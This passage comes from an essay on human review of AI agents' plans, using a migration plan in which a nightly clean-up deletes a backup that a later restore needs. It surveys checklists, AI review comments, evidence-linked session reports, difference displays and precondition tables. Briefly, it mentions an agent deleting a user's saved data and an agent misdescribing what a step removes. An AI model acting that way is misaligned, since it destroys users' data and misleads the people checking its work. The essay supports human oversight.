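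Among the developers who had the instruction but no checklist, the most common explanation for missing the outdated method was a lack of knowledge or experience. One developer had assumed that another part of the software would set the method. An engineer who assumes that the nightly clean-up will spare the migration backup makes the same kind of mistake.

Braz and colleagues summarise older trials of checklists, which gave mixed results. In one, students with a checklist found more faults and raised half as many false alarms. Three others found no significant difference between reading with and without a checklist.

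How these results apply to plan review depends on the fault. A reviewer who knows what to look for can see each security fault by reading a few lines, but can't see the problem with the deleted backup that way. The experiments with radiologists suggest that telling a reviewer to look for security problems could even make them less likely to notice the backup problem. "Look for steps that undo something a later step needs" would be a better instruction for this plan, although these trials didn't test one like it.

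The wording of a checklist item probably matters too. A reviewer who is asked "Does the plan include a backup?" is likely to say yes, because step 3 makes one. To answer "Which backups will exist when the switch takes place?", the reviewer has to find step 8.

Software inspectors have other reading methods that could produce such questions. One is to follow a single scenario from start to finish. An engineer who asked what would happen if the switch failed would go from step 14 to step 17 and then have to look for the backup. Another is to summarize what each part does in one's own words. A summary of step 8 might be "after this, no backup is more than a day old", which is easier to compare with step 17 than a sentence about storage costs. Both methods take time, and a reviewer could still choose the wrong scenario or write a summary that repeats the agent's wording.

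### Comments from an AI model

Many teams now have an AI model comment on a code change before a person reads it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested whether such comments help. Twenty-nine developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. They started some reviews with no comments, some with comments by ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4, and some with comments that pointed out every planted problem. The researchers had written this last set themselves, but told participants that a machine had produced it.

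Developers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT had raised, and they mostly looked where the comments pointed. Compared with developers who had no comments, they reported more minor problems but no more serious ones. They also saved no time and felt no more confident. Even the complete set of comments saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

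Current models would probably find more of the serious problems than GPT-4 did, but developers may not search more widely with a better model, because the complete comments steered them in the same way as ChatGPT's. This steering would do less harm with a better model, since fewer faults would lie outside its comments. When the model misses a conflict, though, the engineer may be worse off with its comments than without them.

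By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, which Fregnan and colleagues describe, reviewers who saw a comment about one bug were no more likely to overlook other kinds of bugs. The comment also reminded them to look for a kind they didn't usually look for. The two results are compatible if reviewers treat one comment as an example and a full set as a finished review. A team could get some of both benefits by having the engineer write down their own objections before opening the model's comments, though neither experiment tested this.

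### Reports that link to the evidence

After an agent finishes, a reviewer may have thousands of lines of messages, commands and results to read. A summary is shorter but may leave out the decision that matters. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a report that lists the agent's important decisions and links each one to the evidence for it.

Software first breaks the record into small pieces, such as a command and its result, and tracks where each came from. It then groups pieces that belong to the same activity and links related groups. This stage follows fixed rules and involves no AI model. A model then reads the organised record and picks out decisions the user should check.

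The researchers tested eight models on three kinds of problem:

- The task description leaves out a rule that the finished program nevertheless follows, so the agent must have chosen it.
- The program departs from the description in a way that existing tests don't catch.
- In a real session, the agent makes a decision to which the user later objects. The model sees only what came before the objection.

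One example of the third kind closely resembles step 8. While cleaning up at the end of a session, an agent deletes saved data that the user may have wanted to keep.

Organising the record helped the models in most cases, but often only a little. On the real sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's three scores (on a 0-to-1 scale) rose from 0.38–0.48 to 0.48–0.60. GPT-5.6 Sol started higher and gained less. These scores measure how well AI models find decisions and evidence, not how many more errors a person would catch. Sun and colleagues also describe five research tasks in which such reports guided a user's checks. These examples illustrate the idea but can't show how much it helps.

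The method has one clear advantage over the display of requirements with green ticks because its evidence comes from the record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own account of them. But a plan awaiting approval has no such record, so the reviewer must work out what the steps will do using only the plan's text and the present state of the system.

### Showing what has changed

When a reviewer has already approved an earlier draft, a difference display can show which lines are new. If the first draft kept backups for 30 days, the display for step 8 might look like this:

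```
Step 8
-  Each night, delete backups more than 30 days old.
+  Each night, delete backups more than 1 day old.
```

Such a display should help for the same reason that people in the flicker experiments found a change quickly when they knew which object to watch. It can help less if the agent has also moved the step, because many tools then show a deletion in one place and an addition in another.

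A difference display can also hide an unchanged step that a change has broken. Step 17 may not appear, although the change to step 8 has made it impossible to carry out. Code review tools have the same weakness when they leave out an unchanged file that a changed line depends on. A better display would add every unchanged step that uses something a changed step affects, which for step 8 would mean every step that makes or uses a backup.

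### Putting related steps side by side

Placing steps 8 and 17 next to each other should make their conflict easier to see, because the reviewer relies less on working memory to compare them. In Baum and colleagues' experiment, most developers found the fault that spanned two files when the tool happened to show both parts together, though that was a single fault in a small change.

Putting conflicting steps next to each other is not enough by itself, since most people in the air-crash experiment overlooked the contradiction in "surviving dead". A reviewer could likewise read "delete backups more than a day old" directly above "restore the backup from step 3" and take them for two ordinary maintenance tasks. The conflict is clear only to someone who also knows the dates, so the display should also include steps 3 and 14.

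Somebody also has to decide which steps belong together, and a search for the word "backup" would miss a step that refers to "old snapshots". It is more reliable to record what each step does to the system and group the steps by what they affect.

### Listing what each step needs and changes

Planning programs in artificial intelligence have long described an action by its preconditions and effects, meaning what must be true before it and what will be true afterwards. A reviewer can do the same in a table. Suppose that the backup takes place at noon on day one and the clean-up runs at midnight:

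| Step | When | Needs | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Noon on day one | The old server is running | A full backup exists |
| 8 | Every midnight | Nothing | Backups more than a day old no longer exist |
| 14 | Day three | The new server holds the customer data | Customers use the new server |
| 17 | Day three, if the switch fails | The backup from step 3 exists | The data is as it was on day one |

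The check then goes as follows:

1. Take each need and find the step that supplies it. Step 17 needs a backup, and step 3 supplies it.
2. Look for any step that could take it away in between. Step 8 removes backups and runs every night.
3. Work out whether it will do so. At the first midnight, the backup is 12 hours old and survives. At the second, it is 36 hours old, and the job deletes it. On day three, step 17 has nothing to restore.

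If the switch were on the afternoon of day one, step 17 would need the backup before the second midnight, and the same check would show no conflict. So the method doesn't flag every plan that contains both a clean-up and a restore, as a reviewer acting only on suspicion might.

The table also shows a problem unrelated to step 8. Even if the backup survived, restoring it on day three would return the data to its day-one state, so customers could lose anything they had added since. Filling in the last cell exposes this problem even if nobody suspected it beforehand.

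A reviewer who works this way makes far fewer comparisons. For example, if a 20-step plan has 30 needs and an average of two other steps affect what each need concerns, the reviewer checks 60 cases instead of 190 pairs of steps. A program could do most of this checking if the table used one name for each thing.

The check can also find conflicts that comparing pairs of steps would miss. For example, when the new server's three rules are written as needs, loading the data needs a tested server, the audit needs loaded data, and the test needs an audited server. Whichever step comes first will lack what it needs, so the plan can't start.

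The logic is sound if the table is right, but the experiments only indirectly support having reviewers use it. People answer direct questions better than they notice contradictions, and the table turns each need into a direct question. However, programmers were poor at recognising incorrect statements about what must be true in a program, so they might also accept a wrong entry in the table. If the agent fills in the table, it may write that step 8 removes "temporary files", and the check will find nothing. It would be safer to have an engineer write the needs, and to take the changes from the commands that will run or from a trial run of the plan on a copy of the system with the clock set forward.

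The engineer can still leave out part of what a step needs. If they write that step 17 needs "a backup that someone has restored successfully", they will find that no step supplies one, because the plan has no restore test. If they write only "a backup", the table will look complete even though the test is missing.
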